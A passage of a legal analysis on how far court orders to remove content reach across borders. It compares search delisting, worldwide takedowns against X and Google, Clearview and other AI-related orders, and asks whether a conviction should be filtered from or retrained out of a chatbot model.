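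Italy's Court of Cassation drew a similar distinction in a February 2022 case about when a person can have a search engine's "cached" copies of pages deleted. According to a summary on the Italian legal site Foroeuropeo, deleting a cached copy affects the engine's ability to answer searches on any keyword, not only on the person's name. A person who qualifies for delisting therefore doesn't automatically qualify for deletion. The court must separately weigh the right to be forgotten against the public's interest in the event as a whole. By analogy, a person entitled to a filter on questions about them would not automatically be entitled to have the model's weights changed.

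The newspaper's report stays online after either kind of removal, so removing the conviction from a model is less drastic than taking down the article. But people can still find a delisted article through other searches, while a model that no longer contains the conviction cannot provide it unless it also searches the web, and its users may not realise that anything is missing.

Changing the weights would also remove the conviction for users everywhere if the company copied the new weights to all its data centres. An AI company could argue that an order to change the weights amounts to worldwide delisting, so the European court's reasons for not requiring worldwide delisting also apply to that order.

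The man would reply that the 2019 judgment concerned what a search engine shows people, not what a company may keep. A company that has to erase a customer's record presumably can't keep a copy in Virginia just because Virginia is outside the EU. If the weights contain his personal data, as the CNIL believes, the same rule should apply to them. No court is known to have chosen between these arguments. The company's argument seems stronger for a public chatbot, because the European judges limited delisting partly out of concern for the public's access to information elsewhere. Changing the model may reduce the information available to people in Canada, while erasing a private customer record would not.

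Nobody can list in advance all the questions that will bring out the conviction, either. A delisting order can specify a name and a set of web addresses, but a chatbot user might ask for a background check on the man or a list of people convicted in Lyon in a certain year, or ask in Portuguese. Google's removal of 345 individual pages failed because Datalink kept moving its content, and even the worldwide order needed repeated amendments, though Equustek could at least supply the new websites' addresses. For a model, the court would have to describe the result it wants, such as the chatbot not revealing the conviction, and then decide how well the company must achieve it. The European phrase "seriously discourage" may help, since it would let a court ask whether ordinary users can still get the information, instead of whether any conceivable prompt can extract it.

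The Canadian majority's reasoning would also apply differently to an AI company. The company would be the defendant and its own product would have generated the statement, so the objection that Google was an innocent outsider would not apply. But Google could change its results cheaply, while retraining a large model is expensive, so a court could more easily justify a worldwide output filter than worldwide retraining.

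The kind of right also matters. The Supreme Court of Canada stressed that it was not ordering the removal of speech that, on its face, engaged freedom of expression. A true statement about a criminal conviction does engage that freedom, and some countries let people repeat such statements indefinitely. GEMA could say with more confidence that most countries protect song lyrics, so under the Canadian court's reasoning it would have a better claim to a worldwide order than the man in Lyon.

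## When have courts ordered posts and images removed worldwide?

A search engine only links to pages that other people host, while a social media company stores its users' posts, so nobody can see a post on its platform once the company deletes it. Like a social media company, an AI company controls what it stores, because it holds its model's weights and can change them.

Courts disagree about whether they can make a social media company remove a post worldwide. Judges in Brazil and India have ordered it, but a judge in Australia refused to. A tribunal in British Columbia penalised X, formerly Twitter, for blocking an image only in Canada, then about a year later accepted the same kind of block as reasonable.

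### Europe: national courts may decide

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* on 3 October 2019, nine days after its judgment on worldwide delisting. A Facebook user had shared a news article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leading Green politician in Austria, and added insults that the Austrian courts found unlawful. Facebook blocked the post in Austria after a first injunction. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed a broader order.

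The EU's e-commerce directive limits what member states can demand of companies that host other people's content. The Court of Justice held that the directive does not stop a national court from ordering a host to remove content worldwide, as long as the order complies with international law. The Court did not explain what international law requires. Costa and Wachowicz (2025), in *Direito digital e soberania jurisdicional no STJ*, read the ruling as leaving national courts free to take specific measures against platforms to protect rights such as privacy. As with delisting, a claimant in Europe therefore needs a basis in national law for worldwide removal.

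The judgment also allows an injunction to cover later posts that convey essentially the same message in different words, provided the injunction is specific enough for the host to find those posts without making its own legal assessment. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, which rarely phrase an answer the same way twice. An order not to say that a man was convicted of fraud is fairly specific, but the company would still have to decide whether "he has had some legal trouble" conveys essentially the same message.

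### India: where did the user upload it?

Later that month, a single judge of the Delhi High Court decided *Swami Ramdev v Facebook*. Ramdev, a yoga teacher and businessman, objected to videos that repeated allegations from a book about him. The platforms were willing to block the videos in India but not elsewhere. The judge ordered them to remove worldwide any of the videos uploaded from India. For videos uploaded from abroad, they only had to block access in India.

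The reasoning is that a person in India put the video onto the company's network, so an Indian court can have that act undone across the whole network. This gives the court a real connection to the content and leaves foreign users' posts to foreign courts. But where a video was uploaded has little to do with the harm it does. If one user uploads a video in Delhi and another uploads the same video in London, viewers in New York lose access only to the Delhi copy. Anyone who expects a court order can avoid worldwide removal by asking a friend abroad to upload the video.

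### Brazil: worldwide effect as a matter of course

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice went further on 12 November 2024, when it rejected, by a majority, an appeal from Google's Brazilian subsidiary. According to Costa and Wachowicz, a YouTube user had uploaded a video whose title alleged that there were rats in food at Liotécnica, a Brazilian food company. YouTube refused to remove the video, and the company sued for removal and damages.

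The majority, led by Justice Nancy Andrighi, relied on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's main internet statute. Article 11 requires online services to follow Brazilian law when they handle personal data or communications, if any part of that activity takes place in Brazil. Andrighi reasoned that the order protected a Brazilian interest under Brazilian rules, and that its effects abroad were a natural result of the internet being global. The court would not consider in the abstract whether the order offended another country's sovereignty. Google would have to show a concrete conflict through the procedure for foreign judgments. Complaints that Brazil was violating international guarantees of free expression should go to bodies such as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

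A dissenting judge replied that a service's worldwide reach does not extend to a Brazilian court, and that nothing in the statute's article on removal orders suggests otherwise. The judge also warned that conflicts with foreign rulings could make Brazilian orders less effective, and that trying to suppress a video may publicise it. Andrighi dismissed the point about publicity as speculation. She also thought it wrong to give up control over a concrete case for fear of offending a value in foreign law.

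The argument about natural effects is weak for a video, because YouTube can block the video in one country and leave it up in the rest. The court therefore chose worldwide removal, which the internet's design did not require. The argument fits a change to a model's weights better, because that change does reach users everywhere.

### Australia: a reasonable step has limits

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a Sydney church. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, gave X a notice requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 listed posts that contained the video. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicant's submissions Interlocutory Hearing*, companies such as Meta and Reddit entirely removed the posts they had been told about. X agreed only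 to block the 65 posts for users with Australian IP addresses.

The Commissioner went to court, and on 22 April Justice Kennett temporarily ordered X to hide the posts behind a notice for all users. He extended that order until he could hear both sides, but on 13 May he refused to extend it again. His reasons are in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024).

The dispute was about how to read the Online Safety Act, which counts material as removed when no user in Australia can access it. Kennett took this to cover everyone physically in the country, including people who use a VPN. Both sides seemed to accept that only worldwide removal would keep the video from all of them. On that reading, the Commissioner's case looks strong, because blocking by IP address leaves the video available to some people in Australia.

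But the Act requires only reasonable steps. Kennett said that what is reasonable may depend on the expense, the technical difficulty, the time allowed and the other interests affected. Only the last was in dispute. The question was whether Australia could reasonably require X to delete the posts. Kennett had no doubt that X could have justified deleting them, and nobody suggested that doing so would have broken American law.

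Kennett thought the Commissioner's reading of the Act was probably wrong, because of comity. Australian courts presume that parliament does not mean to regulate matters that properly belong to another country, unless it clearly says so. The Commissioner's reading would let an Australian official decide what people all over the world could see on X, including people with no connection to Australia. The Act does say that it extends to conduct abroad, but Kennett did not think this was clear enough to give the Commissioner that power.

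He added that he would have refused the injunction anyway. It would have affected millions of people, and the video was still available on other platforms. Expert witnesses for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce it, and he was reluctant to make an order that X could ignore.

Kennett was ruling on a temporary injunction after an urgent hearing, so his reading of the Act was provisional. The case never went to a full trial because the Commissioner dropped it, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court*.

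Another Australian court, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, had taken a different approach in 2017, when it ordered Twitter to remove leaked confidential information worldwide in *X v Twitter* ("X" is an anonymous company unrelated to the platform). Costa and Wachowicz report that the court treated the issue as a matter of making its remedy effective, not as a conflict between jurisdictions. *Global content orders* (Svantesson, 2024) describes Australia's record on the geographical scope of such decisions as mixed.

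### British Columbia: the same tribunal, two answers

The dispute in British Columbia is closer to the Lyon man's, because the person asking for removal was the subject of the content. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides certain disputes without a court, refers to her as TR. CP24's *Elon Musk's X platform handed $100K penalty in landmark B.C. intimate images* (2025) describes her as a transgender woman and the image as doctored to put her head on a masculine body. The province's Intimate Images Protection Act covers some altered images as well as real ones.

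In March 2025 the tribunal's vice-chair, Eric Regehr, ordered internet companies to remove the image from their platforms, delete it and take it out of search engines. By mid-April X had received the order and blocked users in Canada from seeing a post containing the image. X said it blocked the whole country because it could not block a single province. One account kept posting the image. TR kept watching for it and reporting it, and X promptly blocked more posts on six dates between 23 April and 9 June but did not delete them.

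TR, who had no lawyer, asked for a penalty. X replied that British Columbia's power to make laws ends at its borders, so the order to "remove" the image could only mean blocking it. X filed very brief arguments and no evidence, although tribunal staff followed up several times.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Re X Corp* (2025), Regehr concluded that *Equustek*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a worldwide order against Google, did not answer this argument. That injunction rested on the general power of courts to grant fair remedies, while his own power came entirely from a statute. X was therefore in effect arguing that the province could not pass such a statute, a constitutional question that his tribunal has no authority to decide. He had to presume that the statute was valid and that he could make an order with worldwide effect. The decision, often described as a ruling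 for global removal, thus left open the hardest question, which is whether the province could authorize such an order.

X had received an order to remove the image but had only blocked it. A penalty was not automatic, and one factor was whether X had made "every reasonable effort" to comply. Regehr found that it had not. X already deleted posts that broke its own terms of service, so it seemed to have no technical reason for not deleting the image.

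He gave X little credit for acting quickly. He wrote that part of the harm is knowing that people might see the image, and most of the world's population still could. People in Canada could also get around the block with a VPN. He called geoblocking "really not a solution at all". The law allowed a penalty of up to C$5,000 a day, capped at C$100,000, and he imposed the full C$100,000 on 4 September 2025.

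X asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the decision. According to FIPA's *B.C. attorney general deeply disturbed by social media giant's intimate image case*, X said in its petition that it had "promptly complied" by blocking the image in Canada. In a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2025), Attorney General Niki Sharma defended the order and called it clear.

Meanwhile, TR asked the tribunal for another C$100,000 because X had still not deleted the image. This time X filed detailed evidence and raised new arguments. Regehr dismissed her application in a decision published on 2 November 2026. Steacy (2026), in *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*, reports that Regehr regretted X's failure to present its full case earlier but did not consider himself bound by his previous conclusions.

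Regehr again found that X had not met the strict terms of the order, because the image was still on the platform. But this time he found, on grounds of comity, that blocking it in Canada amounted to every reasonable effort, so he could not impose a penalty. X had argued that deletion would enforce a British Columbia law worldwide, and submitted a legal expert's statement that the image would not be illegal in the United States. The expert added that American courts had refused to enforce Canadian orders about online content, and that Canadian law allows greater limits on speech. Regehr accepted that comity affects how a tribunal should read a law whose effects reach other countries.

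His reasoning closely resembles Kennett's. *B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined for not deleting intimate image* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes him describing a court that had refused to "govern a foreign corporation's operations in a foreign country" or intrude on the company's contracts with users around the world. The article does not name the court, but Kennett made both points in similar terms. In both cases, comity limited the effort the law could reasonably expect of X.

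News reports differ about the first penalty. The Canadian Press wrote that Regehr was reversing it. In Steacy's more detailed account, Regehr only refused to impose a second penalty, and X's court challenge to the first had not produced a published decision. The first penalty therefore probably still stands. If so, X owes C$100,000 for a response that the tribunal has since accepted as reasonable.

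The outcome is also awkward for TR, who still has to find new posts of the image and report them. As far as the reports show, the order to delete the image remains in place, but X faces no penalty for disobeying it as long as it blocks each new post in Canada.

X also asked for its legal fees of about US$119,000. Regehr refused, partly because awarding them could deter others from bringing cases against very large companies. He thought TR had acted reasonably and had lost because of complex principles of international law.

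### Why the outcomes differ

The company could easily delete the content in every case, so ease of deletion does not explain these decisions. Regehr called it "a simple matter" in 2025, and the Australian notice listed the exact posts. Ease of deletion removes one objection to a worldwide order but does not give a court a reason to make one.

The seriousness of the harm also does little to explain who wins worldwide removal. A food company worried about its reputation won it in Brazil, while TR, whose case most people would find more sympathetic, eventually lost.

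The results correspond more closely to what the company proved about foreign law. The table includes *Equustek* for comparison and leaves out the Indian case, which the court decided based on where the material was uploaded.

| Decision | Source of the power | What the company showed about foreign law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equustek*, Canada, 2017 | General power to grant injunctions | No actual conflict | Worldwide removal |
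| Liotécnica, Brazil, 2024 | Internet statute | No concrete conflict | Worldwide removal |
| *eSafety v X*, Australia, 2024 | Online safety statute | A US court would not enforce the order | Blocking in Australia probably enough |
| *Re X Corp*, British Columbia, 2025 | Intimate images statute | Nothing | Penalty for blocking only in Canada |
| Second X decision, British Columbia, 2026 | Intimate images statute | The image would be legal in the US | Blocking in Canada enough |

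The two British Columbia decisions are the best evidence for this, because the statute, the image, the parties and the decision-maker were the same in both. But X also raised new legal issues the second time, so the expert's statement may not be the only reason for the result. Such a statement might not have worked in Brazil, where the majority wanted a conflict established through a formal procedure. Daily Journal's *Google sues to block global takedown order from Brazilian court* (2025) reports that Google has since asked an American court to block a Brazilian order to remove YouTube videos worldwide.

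In Australia, X only had to show that other countries might allow the posts and would not enforce the order. That is much easier to prove than a foreign law that forbids deletion, which Google had failed to show in *Equustek*.

It also means that countries have to agree about the particular item. Many countries have laws against sharing intimate images without consent, but an expert for X said that this altered image would be legal in the United States.

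The source of a court's power to order removal seems to matter less than Regehr suggested in 2025. Courts used their general power to grant injunctions to make worldwide orders in *Equustek* and *X v Twitter*, where they could fit the remedy to one wrongdoer. When the power comes from a statute, judges have to ask what the legislature intended, and comity can then narrow general words such as "remove" or "reasonable". But the Brazilian judges also relied on a statute and read it broadly. A statute that expressly provides for worldwide removal probably helps a claimant most.

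The two laws also protect different people. The Australian Act is meant to keep Australians from seeing harmful material, so a block in Australia achieves most of its purpose even if some VPN users get through. British Columbia's Act protects the person in the image, who is harmed wherever people see it. A block in Canada leaves most of that harm in place, as Regehr recognised in 2025. If the 2026 decision relied on the Australian reasoning, it applied an argument from a case where geoblocking suited the law's purpose much better. A court reviewing the dispute might well give this difference more weight.

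### How much of this applies to a model's weights?

The Lyon man is in TR's position, because the law he relies on protects him and not the people who read about him. But the AI company could easily find an American lawyer to state that people in the United States may repeat a true conviction. After the Australian and 2026 decisions, that would be a good argument for limiting removal to users in France or the EU. He would do better with a claim that most countries recognise, such as defamation if the chatbot had invented the conviction, although defamation law also differs between countries.

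X could delete a post with certainty and at almost no cost, but retraining a model is expensive and might not remove the data. Under Kennett's approach, expense and technical difficulty would count against ordering a change to the model's weights, so a claimant who wants worldwide protection should probably ask for an output filter that covers all users.

The Australian case also counts against the argument that a model's weights must be changed because users can get around any filter. Kennett accepted that geoblocking would not stop every Australian from seeing the video and that only worldwide removal would, but he still did not think the law required it.

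One part of the comity argument is weaker for AI companies. When X deletes a post, it also silences its author, who may live in a country where the post is legal. Both Kennett and Regehr were concerned about a platform's relationship with its users abroad. A chatbot's answer has no such author, so a court ordering removal would still deprive foreign readers of information, but it would not override another person's decision to publish it.

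The Indian rule is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer because nobody uploads it. A court could look instead at where the newspaper published its report, where the company trained the model or where a data centre produced the answer, and each would give a different result. If the court chose the place of training, answers from a model trained in the United States would count as foreign content, and the company would only have to block them in India. That would favour companies that train their models abroad, regardless of how much harm the answers did.

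British Columbia's order affected people outside the province because X could not block the image in one province alone. X blocked it in all of Canada, and the tribunal did not object that people in Ontario lost access too. Changing a model's weights could have the same effect on a much larger scale. But X chose how to comply, whereas a court that required a change to the weights would itself be imposing those effects outside its territory and would have to justify them.

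Temporary orders would also be difficult to apply to a model's weights. Kennett could order X to hide the stabbing video from everyone for three weeks while he considered the case, because X could make the posts visible again if it won. An AI company could switch off a filter just as easily. If it changed the weights instead, it could restore the old ones only if it had kept a copy, which would still contain the information the claimant wanted erased.

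## What have courts and regulators already ordered AI companies to remove, and where?

Courts and regulators have ordered AI companies to delete models, photographs and false statements, and in one case to stop processing the data of a country's population. Few of them wrote much about where their orders applied. In practice, an order's geographic reach has depended mostly on what the company had to remove. Once a company destroys a model, nobody anywhere can use it, but a company can correct a false answer for users in one country and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

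### Deleting the whole model

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces model deletion to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. That order covered everything the company had derived even partly from the unlawful data, including algorithms. Later orders use similar language, including the FTC's settlements with the photo app Everalbum and with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) over its children's app Kurbo.

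The FTC's order against Everalbum sets no territorial limit, and a clause about territory was hardly necessary. The FTC acted under American law, but once Everalbum deleted the facial recognition models it had built on its users' photographs, it could not offer those models in any country. A company in this position can still train a new model on lawful data and offer it anywhere.

Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy the model even if very little of its training data was unlawful and that data caused no harm. He thinks the FTC has so far used the remedy where it was plausibly proportionate. In the Lyon man's case, though, two local news reports would be enough under this rule to require the destruction of a whole general-purpose model. He wants courts to consider the company's culpability, the hardship to both sides and to third parties, and any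 narrower remedy. The third parties would presumably include users in the other 149 countries, and a filter is an obvious narrower remedy.

The FTC's orders are also weak precedents. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion and no statute specifically provided for it. Everalbum and WW settled, so neither case tested whether the FTC could force a company to delete a model if the company contested the order.

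European regulators may have a similar power. Kawrani and Joshi, two Indian law students, quote the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, under which an authority might order a company to erase the whole training dataset "and/or the AI model itself". No European authority seems to have given such an order for a general-purpose language model.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Kawrani and Joshi point out that Anthropic promised to delete the pirated files but not its models.

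### Deleting one province's faces

The Canadian orders against Clearview AI come closest to being defined by where the affected people live. Clearview, an American company, sells a search engine for faces, mainly to police forces. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the software copies photographs from public websites, measures each face and converts the measurements into a numerical identifier called a vector. A client who uploads a picture gets back the photographs with matching vectors and links to the pages they came from. The database held about three billion images in 2017 and 30 billion by 2023. The software works regardless of where the people in the photographs are.

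Four Canadian privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation in early 2020, and Clearview left the Canadian market while it was under way. In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner made an order with three parts:

- Clearview may not offer clients in the province a service that uses facial data collected from individuals there without their consent.
- It must make best efforts to stop collecting, using and disclosing such data.
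- It must make best efforts to delete the data it already has.

The first part depends on where the client is, but the other two depend on whose face is in the photograph, so they affect clients everywhere. If Clearview deleted a Vancouver woman's photographs, police in Chicago could no longer find her in its database.

Clearview argued that British Columbia's law did not apply to it. The company said that it no longer had clients in the province, that nobody had shown it used servers there, and that any British Columbian faces in its database were incidental because its software did not take location into account. On 18 February 2026, the Court of Appeal found that this last point weighed against the company. Clearview's business depended on collecting faces from all over the world, and it said it could not exclude British Columbia. The court concluded that access to the province, as to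 every other place, was essential to the business.

Clearview warned that if British Columbia's privacy law applied to it, a single photograph of one British Columbian would bring any company under that law. The court replied that this case concerned systematic collection on an enormous scale. It also saw no problem with the possibility that several regulators might claim authority over the same conduct, because the Supreme Court of Canada had already accepted this for cross-border securities fraud.

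A developer that trains a language model on text from across the web, without sorting it by country, is in much the same position as Clearview. Its inability to tell which text is French would then be a reason for French law to apply. But the court also stressed that Clearview sold its data to people trying to identify someone, and a chatbot developer would say that its business is different.

The second dispute was about whether Clearview could comply. Alberta had made a similar order, and Clearview argued that its technology could not identify which of its images showed people in that province. McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King’s Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025) reports that Justice Feasby rejected this argument, reasoning that a company has no excuse for failing to comply if the way it runs its business makes compliance impossible. According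 to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, he told Clearview to report on its compliance within 50 days, including on steps like those in an earlier Illinois settlement.

The Illinois settlement damaged Clearview's case in British Columbia too. Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting Illinois residents' faces, and to keep clients' searches from examining the Illinois faces already in its database. It told the British Columbia commissioner that it could not do the same for his province but did not say why. It also complained in court that the order's "best efforts" requirement was imprecise, and that the order vaguely covered "individuals" in the province instead of "residents". The Court of Appeal thought the commissioner could reasonably expect Clearview to work out with him what it could do.

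This is a sensible way to deal with a company that will not explain itself, but the court did not define who counts as an individual in British Columbia. The order might cover a tourist from Toronto who posted a selfie in Vancouver, or a Vancouver woman who has since moved to Lyon. The court also did not explain how Clearview should find these people among 30 billion images. A photo of a face does not show where the person lives, so Clearview might have to collect more information about people, such as their addresses, to delete what it has.

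A regional order can become a global one if a company cannot tell residents from everyone else. In its British Columbia appeal, Clearview suggested that people in the province probably made up a minuscule share of its database. Yet in a parallel British case, it argued that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Britain is much bigger than British Columbia, but its residents are unlikely to make up most of a worldwide database. The argument makes more sense if Clearview would have to delete nearly everything to be sure of deleting their faces.

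If the CNIL ordered a company to remove the data of everyone living in France, the company would have to work out who those people are. The Lyon man avoids this problem because he would tell the company who he is. But a language model's weights contain no record of him that the company could find and delete. Clearview can delete a person's record once it finds it, because it stores each photograph with its vector and source link.

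The Clearview ruling does help him on one point. In November 2026, as the previous section described, a British Columbia tribunal refused to penalise X for blocking an image in Canada instead of deleting it. Nine months earlier, the province's Court of Appeal had upheld an order to delete data that Clearview used only for clients abroad, without discussing what those clients would lose. The disputes differ in several ways, but one explanation is that X was showing other people's posts, while Clearview had collected and kept the data itself. The man could argue that an AI company that trained on reports of his trial is more like Clearview.

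The comparison has limits. Justice Feasby also found that Alberta's rules restricted free expression too much, partly because they would cover ordinary search engines. He struck some words from the rules so that companies could more easily use what people post publicly, and he upheld the order against Clearview only because mass facial recognition was not a reasonable purpose. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault suggests that general information services might well have a reasonable purpose.

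These cases may all still be open. In April 2026, Clearview applied for permission to appeal the British Columbia case to the Supreme Court of Canada, and the court's public record, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), showed no decision by early June. OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* lists an appeal in that province for 9 October 2026. Clearview has also challenged a similar order in Quebec, where the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* found no ruling on the merits.

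In Britain, the information commissioner served Clearview with an enforcement notice and a fine of more than £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that he had no power to do so, but a higher tribunal largely disagreed in October 2025. The Court of Appeal scheduled a three-day hearing from 19 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The issues include whether Clearview monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, which would bring a foreign company under British data protection law, and whether it falls outside that law because its clients are foreign governments. No judgment has been found.

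### Keeping one person's data out of training

An order made before training avoids most of these difficulties. Meta planned to train AI on its users' data from May 2025 and to combine data from Facebook, Instagram and its other services. It let users opt out, but according to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms*, one user in the Netherlands went to court because he thought Meta needed his consent first.

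On 19 June 2025 an Amsterdam court prohibited Meta from using a user's data until the court had decided the main case. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* reports that the judges did not decide whether Meta's plan was lawful. They acted mainly because the exchange of data would be irreversible and because the user had made it clear enough that he did not consent.

The order protects one person and needs no terms covering other countries. If Meta leaves his posts out of the training data, the resulting model will not have learned from them, wherever it is used. This is probably the least controversial way for a local court to have a worldwide effect, because Meta does not have to withhold an existing answer from anyone. But the order covers only data that Meta has not yet used, and the model may still learn about him from other people's posts.

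A higher court in Cologne found the same plan lawful. As Rouse's *AI vs Privacy* explains, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI on publicly accessible data and could not have achieved its aim as well by less intrusive means. Meta could therefore train on a German user's public posts but not, for the time being, on the Dutch user's, even though users in both countries would get the same model.

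The Lyon man is too late for an order like this, except where the company's next model is concerned.

### Correcting what a chatbot says

Courts have been quicker to act against false statements. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users from its own account on X. On 6 August 2025 it gave a German user a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning organisation, which denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly.

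In LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025), a regional court prohibited xAI from making or spreading a statement posted on its account, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court held that readers would take the statement as fact and that xAI had adopted it as its own by presenting it on its account, even though an AI system had written it. The court gave xAI a chance to show that the claim was true, but xAI offered nothing.

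The judges explained why they could hear the case but not where xAI had to comply. They had jurisdiction because Grok had replied in German, under a German post, to readers in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that they did not rely on the mere fact that people in Germany can use Grok. The ban mentions no country. It refers to the statement as it appeared in that particular post, which xAI could easily remove for everyone, as X could with the images in the previous section. It is less clear whether xAI would breach the ban if Grok told a user in Chicago the same thing in English.

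The order also leaves the method to xAI. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports a later test in which Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact and, when asked, attributed the correction to the injunction. Grok's explanation is poor evidence of what xAI did, because a chatbot usually has no information about how engineers changed it. xAI may have added an instruction or a filter, or Grok may have found news reports about the case.

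A Munich court applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. It granted two publishing companies a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The summaries had linked the companies to scams and subscription traps, apparently because Google's system confused them with other firms. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the underlying search results did not contain the accusations.

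The Munich court held Google directly liable because it found that an AI Overview contains new statements, which only Google can check against the sources. German courts had treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly liable, because they help people find what others have written. Google argued that users know AI answers are unreliable and can follow the links, but the court did not accept this as an excuse for a summary that readers could understand without opening any of them.

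The injunction prohibits Google from repeating specific claims about the publishers. Neither account mentions a territorial limit or an order to change a model. Google said it would appeal, and no appeal ruling has been found.

Much of the case for regional removal depends on comparing a chatbot to a search engine, and the Munich reasoning also weakens that comparison. If a chatbot's answer is the company's own statement, a court may look to defamation cases against publishers instead of the European rules on delisting. This would help the Lyon man less than someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses, because what the chatbot says about him is true.

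China's Guangzhou Internet Court was more specific about how well a filter must work. In February 2024 it ruled for the company that held the Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, against a website that generated pictures on request. The website had to use measures such as keyword filtering to stop ordinary prompts about Ultraman from producing pictures substantially similar to the originals, but the court did not require a filter that nobody could defeat. The court refused to order the deletion of Ultraman from the training data because the website used another company's model and had not trained it.

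The refusal matters for the many businesses that build products on models they do not own. If the Lyon man sued a French recruitment firm whose chatbot ran on an American model, the firm could filter the chatbot's answers but could not change the model's weights. The filter would apply to the chatbot's users in every country, but not to people who used the model through other products.

### Withdrawing the service from a country

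At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy.

The Garante's order applied to OpenAI's processing of Italians' data, but OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy. A user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a politician in Rome, and the block did not remove anything the model's weights had retained about Italians.

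In April the Garante nevertheless agreed to let ChatGPT return on certain conditions, including clearer information for users and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. People could also ask OpenAI to correct false information about them, or to erase it if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI restored the service that month without having to withdraw or retrain the model. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign, neither of which would have removed anything from the model's weights. OpenAI challenged the decision.

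### Where the orders took effect

The formal limit of an order was often a poor guide to its effect in other countries.

| Order | What had to change | Limit in the order | Effect in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, US | Models | None | Nobody can use the models |
| Clearview, British Columbia | Photographs and vectors | Mainly by whose face it is | Clients would lose those faces |
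| Meta, Amsterdam | Use of data, including for training | One user | New models would not learn from his data |
| xAI, Hamburg | One false statement | No country named | Depends on how xAI corrects it |
| Google, Munich | False claims about two publishers | None reported | Depends on how Google corrects them |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Processing of personal data | People in Italy | Almost none |

The data protection orders here mostly depend on whose data the company holds, whereas the disputes over search results and social media were mainly about which users should lose access. That suits the Lyon man, because an order tied to his data rather than to users' locations also protects him from the recruiter in Montreal. But the Italian case shows that a company may respond to such an order with a geographical block, and that the regulator may take no further action once the company has made other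 changes.

No known order both requires a company to remove information from a language model's weights and specifies which countries' users the removal must cover. The closest is probably the Munich court's July 2026 ruling against the music generator Suno, which bans memorised copies of songs in a model stored in Germany. That limit depends on where the copy is, so it would not help a French court decide whether the man's conviction must be removed for a reader in Canada.

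## What rules decide how far an order reaches and whether other countries enforce it?

A French court considering the Lyon man's request would have no earlier order about a language model to follow, so it would have to rely on the general rules for orders that affect people abroad. Some of these rules limit what the court may demand, and others determine whether an American court would enforce the order if the company refused to comply.

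### Power over the company

In *Penn v Lord Baltimore* (1750), an English court ordered the proprietor of Maryland to carry out an agreement about his colony's border with Pennsylvania. The court could not enforce its order in Maryland, but it could punish Lord Baltimore for disobeying because he was in England. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on the same kind of power in *Equustek*. If an AI company has an office or money in France, a court in Lyon can likewise order it to change a filter or a set of weights in Virginia, and penalise it in France if it doesn't.

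Taken alone, this principle would let every court with power over a company decide what the company does everywhere. Comity is one reason judges hold back. English courts, for example, can freeze a defendant's assets anywhere in the world. Since *Babanaft v Bassatne*, a case from the late 1980s, they have generally added a clause that lets foreign banks and other third parties abroad ignore the order unless a court in their own country enforces it, but the clause does not protect the defendant. A similar clause in an order about an AI model might protect a foreign cloud company that hosts the weights, but not the developer.

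Judges have a further reason for restraint when their power comes from a statute, because courts in many countries presume that statutes do not regulate conduct abroad. This presumption helped X in Australia in 2024. However, it only guides how courts interpret a statute, so an AI company could no longer rely on it in a European court if the EU's legislature wrote that erasure from an AI model must take effect worldwide.

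When one right restricts another, European courts apply a proportionality test. They ask whether the measure serves its purpose, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether its benefit justifies the burden it imposes. For the Lyon man, extending a filter from France to the whole EU would protect him from an employer in Brussels, and extending it to Canada would protect him from the recruiter in Montreal. Extending it to Japan would probably gain him nothing. The test can therefore support either global or regional removal, depending on the case, and a claimant whose career spans several continents could justify a wider order than one who has never left Lyon. Courts also weigh what the company must do to comply, which is another reason to prefer a filter over retraining.

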